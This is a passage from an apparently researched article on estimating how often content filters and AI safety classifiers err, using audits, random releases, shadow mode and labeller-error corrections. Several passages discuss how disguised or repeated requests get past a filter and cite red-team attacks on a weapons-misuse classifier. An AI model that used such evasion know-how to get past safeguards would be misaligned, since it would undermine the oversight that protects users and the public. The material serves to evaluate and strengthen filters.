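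Analysts can instead assume a limit on how strongly the lists are related, as in *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020). The odds ratio is one measure of this relationship, and it equals 1 for independent lists. With ten shared cases, assuming an odds ratio between 1 and 5 would put the total between 400 and 1,160. That range includes the true 1,000, but the operator could not check that 5 was high enough.

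A random audit makes the lists independent, because chance alone decides which cases it includes. In *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose adding a small random sample to voluntary disease testing in places such as retirement homes. The voluntary tests need not be representative, but the sample must be drawn without regard to who has already been tested, and almost everyone selected must take part.

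In the running example, the overlap would be too small to use. An audit of 95,000 requests would find about 96 missed harms, but only about two of them would be among the 20 that people reported. The estimate would be 1,920 with one shared case, 960 with two and 640 with three, and it would be undefined with none because the formula would divide by zero.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, discuss a better formula that uses the known sampling rate instead of the overlap:

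total = reported harms + harms found only by the audit / sampling rate.

Here the estimate is 20 + 94 / 0.096, or about 1,000. The reports barely improve the precision, because they reveal only 2% of the missed harms and the other 98% must be estimated from the audit. In Lyles and colleagues' simulations, voluntary testing found about 55% of cases, so combining the two sources helped much more. A social platform whose users report most of one kind of harm could benefit in the same way.

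### What duplicate reports reveal

When several people can report the same incident, the number of duplicates shows how readily people report. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses this idea to study complaints to city authorities about problems such as damaged trees. A city doesn't know when a branch fell or how many fallen branches nobody reported. But once someone reports a branch, the city knows it is there and can estimate the reporting rate from the duplicates that follow.

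The method counts the later reports of each incident until the city inspects it, repairs it or a fixed period ends. The reporting rate is then

λ = later reports of all incidents / total time watched.

If reports arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the average wait for the first one is 1/λ. Liu and colleagues removed repeat complaints by the same caller, then applied a more detailed version of this model to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. They estimated that people took an average of 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the averages were 111 and 221 days. Reporting was also faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates. A city that only counted complaints could mistake slow reporting for a lack of problems.

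A social platform could use the same model to estimate how many harmful posts nobody reported. Suppose it watches 100 reported posts for five days each and receives another 100 reports about them. The rate is 100 / 500, or 0.2 reports per post per day. A post that stays up for ten days would get an average of two reports, and the chance of getting none would be e⁻², or about 14%. If people had reported 865 such posts, the total, including unreported posts, would be about 1,000.

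This works only if unreported posts differ from reported ones only by chance. Posts in a private group whose members all approve of them might never be reported, and duplicate reports on other posts would not reveal them. A coordinated campaign to report one post would also distort the estimate by making people seem more willing to report than they are. Liu and colleagues say that their method suits public incidents with separate witnesses and does not easily handle private ones. It is therefore of little use for a private chat, where there is rarely a witness who wants to report.

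### Misuse too rare for any sample

Some misuse, such as real help with a biological weapon, could be so serious that a single missed case matters. If this happened in one of every ten million requests that a filter let through, reviewers would have to check about 30 million at random for a 95% chance of finding one. To estimate the rate to within 20%, they would need to check about 960 million. Checking high-scoring requests more often helps only if the dangerous request scored high, and the filter may have missed it because it scored low.

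The usual alternative is to plant test cases. Testers write requests that the policy clearly forbids, send them through the filter and count how many it blocks. They know in advance that every request should be blocked, so they don't have to search through harmless traffic to find harmful requests. If the filter blocks 190 of 200 planted requests, it catches about 95% of requests like those, with a confidence interval from 91% to 97%.

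This catch rate doesn't show how much harm gets through, because the testers decided how many requests to send. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests would miss five of 100 real attempts but 500 of 10,000. The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of real attempts. Suppose tests show that the filter catches 99% of plainly worded requests and 40% of disguised ones. Its miss rate would be about 7% if a tenth of real attempts were disguised and about 30% if half were. The tests can't measure that mix, or how often the filter would miss disguises that the testers haven't thought of.

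A planted test also usually measures one attempt at a time, while a determined person can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from each refusal and the operator may ban the account. To measure the success rate of repeated attempts, testers would have to let each attacker adapt and retry, then count how many attackers succeed before the operator stops them.

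## When must some blocked cases be let through to learn the truth?

Reviewers and planted tests can show whether a filter followed its policy, but not what would have happened if it had decided differently. Estimating that is called counterfactual evaluation. For some outcomes, the only direct way to do it is to let a few randomly chosen blocked cases through and observe what happens.

Bail is the standard example of selective labels, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for the hearing. Judges tend to release the people they trust most, so even if 90% of released defendants return, the share of jailed defendants who would have returned could be far lower.

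### Stripe's fraud filter

The payments company Stripe uses a filter called Radar to block payments that look fraudulent. If Radar allows a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually disputes it, though this can take a couple of months. If Radar blocks the payment, there is no charge to dispute, so Stripe never learns whether it was fraud. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, explained how the company dealt with this.

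In his invented example, Radar gives each payment a risk score and blocks those above 50, except for a random 5% that it lets through.

| Risk score | Payments | Allowed | Fraudulent among allowed | Each stands for | Estimated frauds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 or below | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 905,000 | 14,000 | | 90,000 |

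Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so precision is 80% and the wrongful share is 20%. The filter's rule catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, so recall is 89%. The false positive rate is about 20,000 / 910,000, or 2.2%.

Recall is this easy to estimate only because cardholders have a strong reason to report the fraud that Radar misses. An AI company that let through 5% of the cases it would normally block would learn about its wrongful blocks, but it would still have to search for the harms its filter missed.

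Stripe's *How we built it* later put the false positive rate at 0.1% and the fraud rate at about one in 1,000 payments. In a million payments, that would mean about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongful blocks, so at least half of all blocks would be wrongful even if Radar caught every fraud. The article doesn't explain how Stripe measured either rate, and the fraud rate may leave out some frauds that Radar blocked.

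### Releasing fewer of the obvious cases

The experiment in the example lets through 4,000 frauds. Many of them score close to 100, meaning the filter rates them as almost certain fraud, and Stripe learns little by confirming this. Manapat therefore recommended a release rate that falls as the score rises, perhaps to one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for the highest scores. He imagined a risk team that accepts $10,000 a month in losses from fraud it lets through on purpose and wants to spend most of that on payments near the threshold.

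Suppose 40,000 of the blocked payments score from 51 to 70, of which 22,000 are fraudulent, and 60,000 score higher, of which 58,000 are fraudulent. Releasing 10% of the lower-scoring payments and 1% of the higher-scoring ones lets through about 2,780 frauds, compared with 4,000 if Stripe releases 5% of all blocked payments. If Stripe estimates each group separately, the margin of error on precision rises only from 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points.

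Stripe records each payment's chance of release and uses it for inverse-probability weighting. Manapat illustrated the calculation with four allowed payments:

| Risk score | Chance of release | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

The same four payments can be used to evaluate thresholds that Stripe has never tried:

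| Block above | Total weight blocked | Fraud blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Four payments are far too few for a reliable estimate, but with millions of them Stripe could compare any number of thresholds or new models on the same records. An ordinary experiment would need a separate group of customers for each threshold or model.

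Very low release rates make the estimates unstable. When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window. In the 5% example, one extra legitimate payment with a weight of 10,000 would lower the estimated precision from 80% to 73%.

Stripe also has to decide what counts as one case. A fraudster may try the same card ten times. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of release, the fraudster would have a 40% chance of getting at least one through, and the ten results would not be independent. Manapat solved this by releasing or blocking the whole checkout session. An AI company would similarly have to randomise by user or conversation, since people reword blocked requests.

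The release rate can change over time. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, worked out how to balance the harm done while learning against better decisions later. When all cases look alike, the best policy is to accept more of them at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. If fraudsters change their methods, though, old outcomes become less useful and the operator has to start learning again.

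### Why a retrained model looked worse

Manapat also described a company that trains a fraud model, uses it for a year and then trains a replacement on the latest payments. The new model has the same design and the same amount of data, but performs much worse, first in tests and then in use. The main cause is that the first model removed most of the fraud from the new model's training data. Fraudsters also adapt, but he didn't think this explained such a large drop.

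In the Stripe example, if Stripe let no blocked payments through, the allowed payments would include only 10,000 of the 90,000 frauds, the ones the first model failed to recognise. Manapat explains in an earlier talk of the same name that a new model trained on them becomes biased towards the kinds of fraud that remain, and is trained on few examples of the obvious kinds.

Testing only on allowed payments is also misleading. Suppose a new model catches all 80,000 of the obvious frauds and half of the other 10,000. Its true recall is 94%, but its measured recall would be only 50%. The old model's measured recall would be zero, because it had allowed all of the frauds in the test. To fix both problems, Stripe includes the randomly released payments in training and testing, and counts each as 20 payments if the release rate was 5%.

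### Which questions about an AI filter require a release

Reviewers can usually judge a blocked request from its text, so an AI company doesn't need Stripe's experiment to estimate its wrongful share. But the company may still want to know whether the user would have harmed someone with the answer, whether the model would have refused anyway, or whether the block drove the user away.

A block's effect on whether users stay is the easiest to measure with a random release. Suppose the filter blocks 2,000 users over harmless-looking questions about medicines, and the company randomly lets half through. Within a week, 300 of the 1,000 blocked users and 220 of the 1,000 released users stop using the assistant. The block therefore drove away about 80 users per 1,000, give or take 38. Without the released group, the company might have blamed the block for all 300 departures.

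Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable, is a partial release. A company could randomly give some blocked users a weaker model's answer and others a plain refusal, then compare how many leave. This is less risky than releasing the stronger model's answer, but the company wouldn't learn what users would have done with that answer. What users do with the two models' answers may differ most for the requests that matter most, where only the stronger model could have given real help.

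### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a company runs a filter on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a new Anthropic filter in this mode, on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The filter is meant to stop people tricking the model into helping with dangerous weapons. It flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system.

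These are flag rates, not error rates. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05%, but the share of flags that were mistakes could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A filter can also flag fewer requests by missing more harm, which is why Cunningham and colleagues separately paid people to attack it. The same paper gives a flag rate of 0.073% for its own version of the earlier design, so much of the drop from 0.38% may not be due to the new design.

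Reviewers can turn flags into error rates by checking a random sample. If they want to compare a new filter with the one in use, they only need to sample the requests on which the two disagree. Suppose a new filter, running in shadow mode, would block 9,000 requests in the running example. It agrees with the current filter on 7,000 blocks, adds 2,000 and drops 3,000. Reviewers estimate that 1,400 of the added blocks and 2,700 of the dropped ones are wrongful. The new filter would make

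- 6,000 + 1,400 − 2,700 = 4,700 wrongful blocks, and
- 4,000 + 600 − 300 = 4,300 correct blocks.

Its wrongful share would be 52% instead of 60%, and its recall 86% instead of 80%.

For outcomes that reviewers can't judge from the text, shadow mode can check a new filter's decisions only on cases the current filter let through. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When an AI model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right. When the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record. A stricter filter is therefore much easier to evaluate this way than a more lenient one.

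When nothing is blocked, users also don't reword their requests, give up or look for a way round the filter, so its flag rate may change once it starts blocking people.

### Generating an answer and withholding it

A company can find out whether the model would have refused a blocked request anyway by running the model on it without sending the answer to the user. Suppose the company does this for all 10,000 blocks in the running example. The model refuses 3,000 of the 4,000 forbidden requests and gives harmful answers to the other 1,000. It also refuses 1,000 of the 6,000 allowed requests. The filter therefore prevented 1,000 harmful answers, not 4,000, and withheld 5,000 answers that users should have had, not 6,000.

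Companies and researchers often report only the combined refusals of the filter and the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately. They put the same text filter in front of two openly available models and ran tests of 100 harmful requests each. The filter's share of all refusals depended on what it could read:

| What the filter could read | Filter's blocks | Model's own refusals | Filter's share |
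|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None of the harmful text | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

A filter in real use would never receive the original, undisguised request, so the 99% came from how the test was set up. Someone who saw only the total number of refusals could not tell how many came from the filter.

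Zhang and colleagues stress that the filter's share of refusals differs from its share of the harm prevented, because the filter acts first and gets credit for blocking requests that the model would have refused. To measure what the filter added, they ran the same models without it. For every 100 disguised requests, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and reduced the number of harmful answers by 9 to 20. The model would probably have refused the other blocked requests or answered them harmlessly.

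This method uses computing time and can create dangerous text that the company has to keep secure. The model may also answer differently on another attempt, so one private answer isn't conclusive. An assistant that sends emails or runs code can't do so in private unless the company builds a realistic simulation. Because the user never sees the answer, the company still can't learn what the user would have done with it.

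### Decision-makers who differ in strictness

Sometimes the releases have already happened because some decision-makers are more lenient than others. If a court assigns defendants to judges at random, each judge sees a similar mix of people, and lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, so the outcomes of those releases can be observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this difference between judges in a method called contraction.

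Suppose the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them fail to return. Researchers want to test an algorithm that would release only 800. They start with the 900 and remove the 100 the algorithm rates riskiest. If 40 of those 100 failed to return, 50 failures remain, or 5% of the judge's 1,000 cases. If a stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 70 fail to return, that judge's rate is 7%, so the algorithm seems to choose better.

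Contraction can't test an algorithm that would release more than 900 defendants, because nobody knows what the 100 people whom the lenient judge kept in jail would have done if released. The result is also less reliable if the algorithm would have released many of those 100.

Combining decision-makers can give tighter limits than using the most lenient one alone, as in a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour explains. Suppose an AI model would approve 700 of every 1,000 loan applicants, and the lender assigns applicants at random to officers who follow one of two rulebooks. The table shows what happens to those 700 under each rulebook.

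| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted | Possible defaults among the 700 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict officers | 550 | 540 | 10 | 10 to 160 |
| Lenient officers | 600 | 500 | 100 | 100 to 200 |
| Both combined | | at least 540 | at least 100 | 100 to 160 |

The strict officers produce the gain by finding more of the people who repay. Two versions of a filter that use the same score with different thresholds would not produce this gain, because the lenient version allows everything the strict version allows.

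Chen, Li and Mao's *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrument, like the randomly assigned appeal notice described earlier. Under a strong assumption, it gives an exact answer instead of limits. Suppose a lenient fraud filter allows 9,000 of 10,000 payments, including 270 frauds, and a strict one allows 8,000 of 10,000 similar payments, including 80 frauds. The formula is

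fraud rate = extra frauds allowed / extra payments allowed = 190 / 1,000 = 19%.

That rate would mean 1,900 frauds among all 10,000 payments, which is impossible. There can be at most 1,270, even if all 1,000 payments that the lenient filter blocked were fraudulent. The estimate is too high because the formula assumes that the extra payments are typical of all payments, when they are much riskier than the 8,000 that both filters allow.

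More precisely, the effect of strictness on the chance of release must be unrelated to any unrecorded facts that predict the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao consider this assumption too strong for many uses and also derive limits that don't need it. They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with ten simulated loan officers. Models trained using the limits predicted repayment better than those trained using the exact formula, even in the simulations where the assumption was true. This may be because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate.

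Even a single cutoff allows a limited comparison without releasing cases at random. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) used regression discontinuity on a dataset of 412 million Facebook comments. This method compares cases just above a cutoff for automatic action with cases just below it. The two groups should be almost alike, so a difference in what happens next is probably due to the action. The result applies only to cases near the cutoff, not to those the filter classifies with the highest confidence.

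### When a release would be wrong

Random release is defensible when a mistake would do little damage and someone can put it right. A payment company can refund a fraudulent charge, and a platform can delete a spam post an hour later. But a mistake may harm people who didn't choose to run the experiment. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the business that made the sale normally has to return the money, so a payment company that deliberately lets suspected fraud through should cover any losses itself.

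An operator can reduce the risk by releasing only cases that a second check finds harmless. *SIRF* (2026) describes an experiment on a Chinese-language platform that freezes accounts it suspects of breaking its rules. The platform randomly split users into two groups and, in one of them, unfroze accounts that a new AI model was confident were innocent. Weekly activity in that group was about 10% higher. This is weak evidence that the accounts were innocent, because frozen accounts can do little, so unfreezing scammers would also raise activity. We also can't learn from this experiment about frozen accounts that the model was less sure of, since the platform didn't release them.

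Releasing blocked requests at random to get a more precise error estimate is indefensible when a single mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose an AI company blocks 4,000 biology requests, and one in 1,000 would lead to serious harm if the model answered. Releasing 5% of them would mean answering 200, with an 18% chance that at least one answer led to serious harm.

Reweighting can't supply the missing outcomes for a category in which nobody is released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of people arrested for murder in New Hampshire, who may be ineligible for bail. They suggest that when almost all experts would refuse a case, researchers should treat the experts' prediction as the true outcome. This may be reasonable when the experts know the field well, but an operator can't use it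 to check its own filter, because counting every consistently blocked request as a correct block assumes that the filter is right about those requests.

Doctors face the same limit when they treat people who are unconscious after a cardiac arrest. If they withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), the potential for recovery was unknown because of withdrawal of treatment or another fatal complication. A model trained on data that labeled all 1,429 as unable to recover would mostly predict when doctors withdraw treatment.

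Instead, three to five experts read each of the 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment. Shen and colleagues treated these estimates as informed opinion, not as the truth. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could give quite different chances of recovery for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes, and no data could show whether the closer agreement was worth the loss of accuracy.

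In the same way, an AI company could ask experts how much harm its blocked biology requests might have caused. Their estimates would help the company decide how strict the filter should be, but it could not check them against what would have happened. If the filter correctly blocked 4,000 requests, the company's records would look the same whether or not this had prevented an attack.

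## What happens when the people or models labelling the audit make mistakes?

A labeller is any person or AI model that judges whether a case breaks the policy. Even rare labelling mistakes can nearly double an estimate of missed harm, while barely changing an estimate of wrongful blocks. Appeals and audits both depend on labellers' judgments, and most of the calculations so far have assumed that those judgments are correct, apart from the allowance for mistaken reversals.

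### Recovering the true rate from the measured one

Suppose a labeller marks a share r of the forbidden cases as forbidden, and wrongly marks a share f of the allowed ones too. If the true share of forbidden cases is θ, the labeller will measure

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

The first term is the real violations it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

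Dobi and colleagues study labelling errors in Pinterest's daily estimates of harmful content, for which a language model labels the sampled posts. In one example, 0.1% of content is harmful, and the model catches 90% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean content. The measured rate is therefore 0.09% + 0.0999%, or about 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Subtracting the 0.1% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.899, which is the 90% catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, corrects the estimate to 0.1%.

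In the running example, the filter let through 990,000 requests, of which 1,000 were harmful. The same labeller would flag 900 of the harmful requests and 989 of the harmless ones, so more than half of the requests it flagged would be harmless.

On the 10,000 blocks, however, it would mark 3,600 of the 4,000 correct blocks as forbidden and only six of the 6,000 wrongful ones, so the measured wrongful share would be 64% instead of 60%. Even if it marked 10% of the wrongful blocks as forbidden, the measured share would be 58%, because its two kinds of mistake would partly cancel out.

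The mistakes cancel exactly when θ = f / (1 − r + f). The labeller overestimates the share of forbidden cases when θ is below that value and underestimates it when θ is above. In the Pinterest example, the value is just under 1%.

### The cost of measuring the labeller's errors

When harm is rare, the correction can take more expert time than it saves. Suppose a model labels all 990,000 requests, and the operator already knows that the model catches 90% of harms. To estimate the number of missed harms to within 20%, experts would have to check about 116,000 harmless requests to measure f precisely enough. A plain random audit would need about 95,000 checks.

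Rechecking only the requests the model flagged takes much less work. If experts reviewed a random 400 of the 1,889 flagged requests, they could estimate that about 900 were real harms, give or take 80, but they would learn nothing about the 100 harms the model overlooked.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to check only the items a model flags. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so a review of the flagged adverts would have found few mistakes. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. As a result, estimates from the raw labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

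Pinterest normally publishes its uncorrected rate and tracks the labeller's errors separately. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias is nearly as large as the changes the company wants to detect. If the rate suddenly jumps, the company reruns the labeller on the same posts and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts.

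The correction can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects but an AI judge flagged nothing, so no correction based on the judge's output could have recovered those defects.

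### Why the error rates must come from the same population

Labellers make more mistakes on hard cases, and some groups of requests contain more hard cases than others. A harmless request that the filter blocked probably looks more dangerous than one it allowed, and an appealed block may be even harder to judge.

Suppose the labeller marks 10% of wrongly blocked requests as harmful, but the operator corrects its estimate using the 0.1% rate it measured on ordinary traffic. It would then estimate that 53% of blocks were wrong, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 58%. The opposite mistake, using the 10% rate to correct the estimate for requests the filter let through, is worse. The operator would then estimate that about −12% of those requests were harmful.

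Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check a random subsample of the same daily sample that the model labels, and apply the same weights. A set of cases that experts happened to have labelled already could give the wrong error rates, even if every expert label was correct.

Borrowed error rates are especially risky when comparing two systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to the same biology questions. For one judge, r − f was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Because the correction divides by r − f, a small mismatch in error rates can have a large effect when r − f is low. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. A company comparing two filters should therefore measure the labeller's errors separately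 on each filter's blocks.

### Combining many model labels with a few expert labels

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids estimating r and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's rate over all cases and subtract its average error on a random sample that experts have also labelled:

estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ − (1/n) Σ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ).

The first sum covers the N cases that the model labelled and the second covers the n cases that experts checked. Here ŷ is the model's label and y the expert's, each 1 for a wrongful block and 0 for a correct one. The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

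1.96 × √(s²_error / n + s²_model / N),

where s²_error is the variance of ŷ − y and s²_model is the variance of the model's labels.

Suppose a model labels all 10,000 blocks in the running example and calls 58% of them wrongful. Experts check a random 400.

| | Expert says wrongful | Expert says correct | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model says wrongful | 216 | 16 | 232 |
| Model says correct | 24 | 144 | 168 |
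| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The model labelled 232 of the 400 blocks wrongful and the experts labelled 240, so the model's rate is two percentage points too low. Adding two points to the model's 58% gives an estimate of 60%, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The 400 expert labels alone would give a margin of 4.8 points, and experts would have to check about 880 blocks to match prediction-powered inference (PPI).

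Prediction-powered inference (PPI) helps less when harms are rare. The model in the Pinterest example mislabels about 1.1 of every 1,000 items, slightly more than the number that are harmful, so plain PPI would be no more precise than the expert labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. It would cut the number of expert checks from 95,000 to about 57,000, which is still a very large audit.

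*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a bad model makes PPI estimates less precise but does not bias them, as long as nobody used the expert-labelled cases to build the model. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even adjusting the model's prompt after reading its disagreements with the experts violates this condition, because the model's accuracy on those cases then overstates its accuracy on the rest.

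For PPI, the expert sample must also be random. If the experts instead checked the 340 appeals, they would find 300 wrongful blocks, while a model with the same error rates would find 274. PPI would then estimate a wrongful share of 66%, when the true share is 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction can still work when the expert sample has a different share of wrongful blocks from the audit. The appeals would give r = 90% and f = 10%, and the correction would recover the true 60%.

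This can replace a random audit only if the model errs as often on appealed blocks as on similar blocks that nobody appealed. If users mostly appealed confusing cases and the model wrongly marked 20% of the allowed ones, the correction would give 69%. The operator couldn't detect this from the appeals.

### Tests with language-model judges

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers. Two AI judges predicted the choices for three pairs of chatbots, and each correction used human labels for about 10% of the comparisons. In three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the 90% confidence interval from the judge's raw labels never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. The PPI++ interval contained it about 90% of the time, as it should. The Rogan–Gladen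 interval always contained it, but only because it was 76 to 96 percentage points wide.

The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. Intervals from the 40 to 50 human labels alone would have been about 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges don't seem to have been worth using. Lee and colleagues similarly found that, with the Rogan–Gladen correction, none of the seven judges they tried on this kind of data improved on human labels alone, although one did on an easier benchmark.

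A model's labels still need correcting when they agree closely with people's. Arawjo had six models score 860 essays on four topics and averaged the results. On a sample, their agreement with trained raters had a kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement". The models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics, but the trained raters' scores for all the essays did not. The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. PPI with 30 human-scored essays per topic removed the false finding. A filter's auditors could make the same mistake if they compared languages using a model that is harsher on one of them.

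### Errors that no interval shows

Both corrections treat the expert's answer as the truth. Suppose the policy allows general explanations of how toxins work, but the filter's developers, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all think it forbids them. If 1,500 of the 6,000 wrongful blocks are of this kind, the auditors will count them as correct and estimate that 45% of blocks are wrongful. Appeals won't expose the error, because the reviewers will reject them. Checking 400 blocks gives an interval from 40% to 50%, and checking 4,000 gives one from about 44% to 46%, but neither includes the true share of 60%.

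AI labellers can make the same mistakes even when they don't share instructions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that each err on 8% of cases would both be wrong on 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, two judges would both be wrong on about 5% of cases, so the second would miss roughly 60% of the first one's mistakes.

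*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models by accepting wrong answers they would also have given, especially when both models came from the same company. This is a reason not to audit a filter with a model closely related to the one that runs it. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one, so using a judge from another company may not help much.

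Even very different systems can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that they were wrong on the same cases. The paper suggests possible causes, including overly literal reading and conventions that the instructions never stated, but its data can't show which are responsible. Another way to find errors is to look for contradictions, such as a model accepting both a claim and its opposite. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this fails when the models are consistently wrong.

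To find a shared misreading, an operator needs someone who didn't learn the policy from the same guidance. The people who wrote the policy could label a small random sample without seeing anyone else's verdict. If they repeatedly disagree with the auditors on one topic, the cause is probably the guidance rather than careless reviewing. At Pinterest, experts examine harmful-looking posts that have many views and keep turning up in the daily samples, and decide whether each reveals an unclear policy, a new threat or a labelling mistake.

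### When reviewers disagree

Some cases have no clear answer under the written policy. Dobi and colleagues report that most of the labeller's false alarms are borderline content, not plainly harmless posts. Yang and colleagues use invented data on three reviewers to show how to find the questions that produce disagreement. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another, which suggests rewriting the second question before blaming the reviewers.

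Having several people review each item can reduce careless errors. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, a majority vote of three people caught 3.3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and wrongly flagged 1.9 points fewer of the clean items. Single reviewers must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the clean items in that test set. If they did the same on ordinary content, where 0.1% of items were violations, their false alarms would outnumber the real violations by about 20 to one.

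In blind double review, two people judge each case without seeing the filter's decision or each other's answer, and an expert settles disagreements. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form showed the AI judge's verdict, which can pull people towards it. Farahat also found inconclusive evidence that a reader classified job adverts differently when the salary was visible.

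If two reviewers each err on 10% of 400 cases and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 72 cases and make the same mistake on about four. If they share half of their errors, they will disagree on 40 cases and make the same mistake on 20. An expert who sees only the disagreements would miss five times as many errors with the second pair, even though that pair looks more reliable because it disagrees less often.

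When even experts can't settle a case, the operator can report the wrongful share under both a strict and a lenient reading of the policy. Suppose reviewers agree that 210 of 400 blocks were wrongful and 130 were correct, but find the other 60 borderline. If the policy forbids all the borderline requests, the wrongful share is 210 / 400, or 52.5%. If it allows them, the share is 270 / 400, or 67.5%. With sampling error, the full range is about 48% to 72%. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but closing the 15-point gap between the readings would require a clearer policy.

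The operator must use the same reading of the policy for blocks and missed harms. Suppose the filter also let through 1,000 clearly forbidden requests and 2,000 borderline ones. Under the strict reading, it made 4,750 correct blocks and missed 3,000 harms, so its recall was 61%. Under the lenient reading, it made 3,250 correct blocks and missed 1,000 harms, so its recall was 76%. An operator that read the policy strictly for blocks and leniently for missed harms would report 83%, which is higher than the recall under either reading.

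## What do AI companies and platforms publish, and can outsiders check it?

Companies publish four kinds of figure about their filters: how often a filter fires, how often appeals succeed, how often the filter errs on test questions, and how often reviewers find mistakes in a random sample of its decisions. Only the last measures how often the filter is wrong in real use.

| Figure | Example | What it leaves out |
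|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | Anthropic's filters fired in under 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions (June 2026) | Whether the filter was right to fire |
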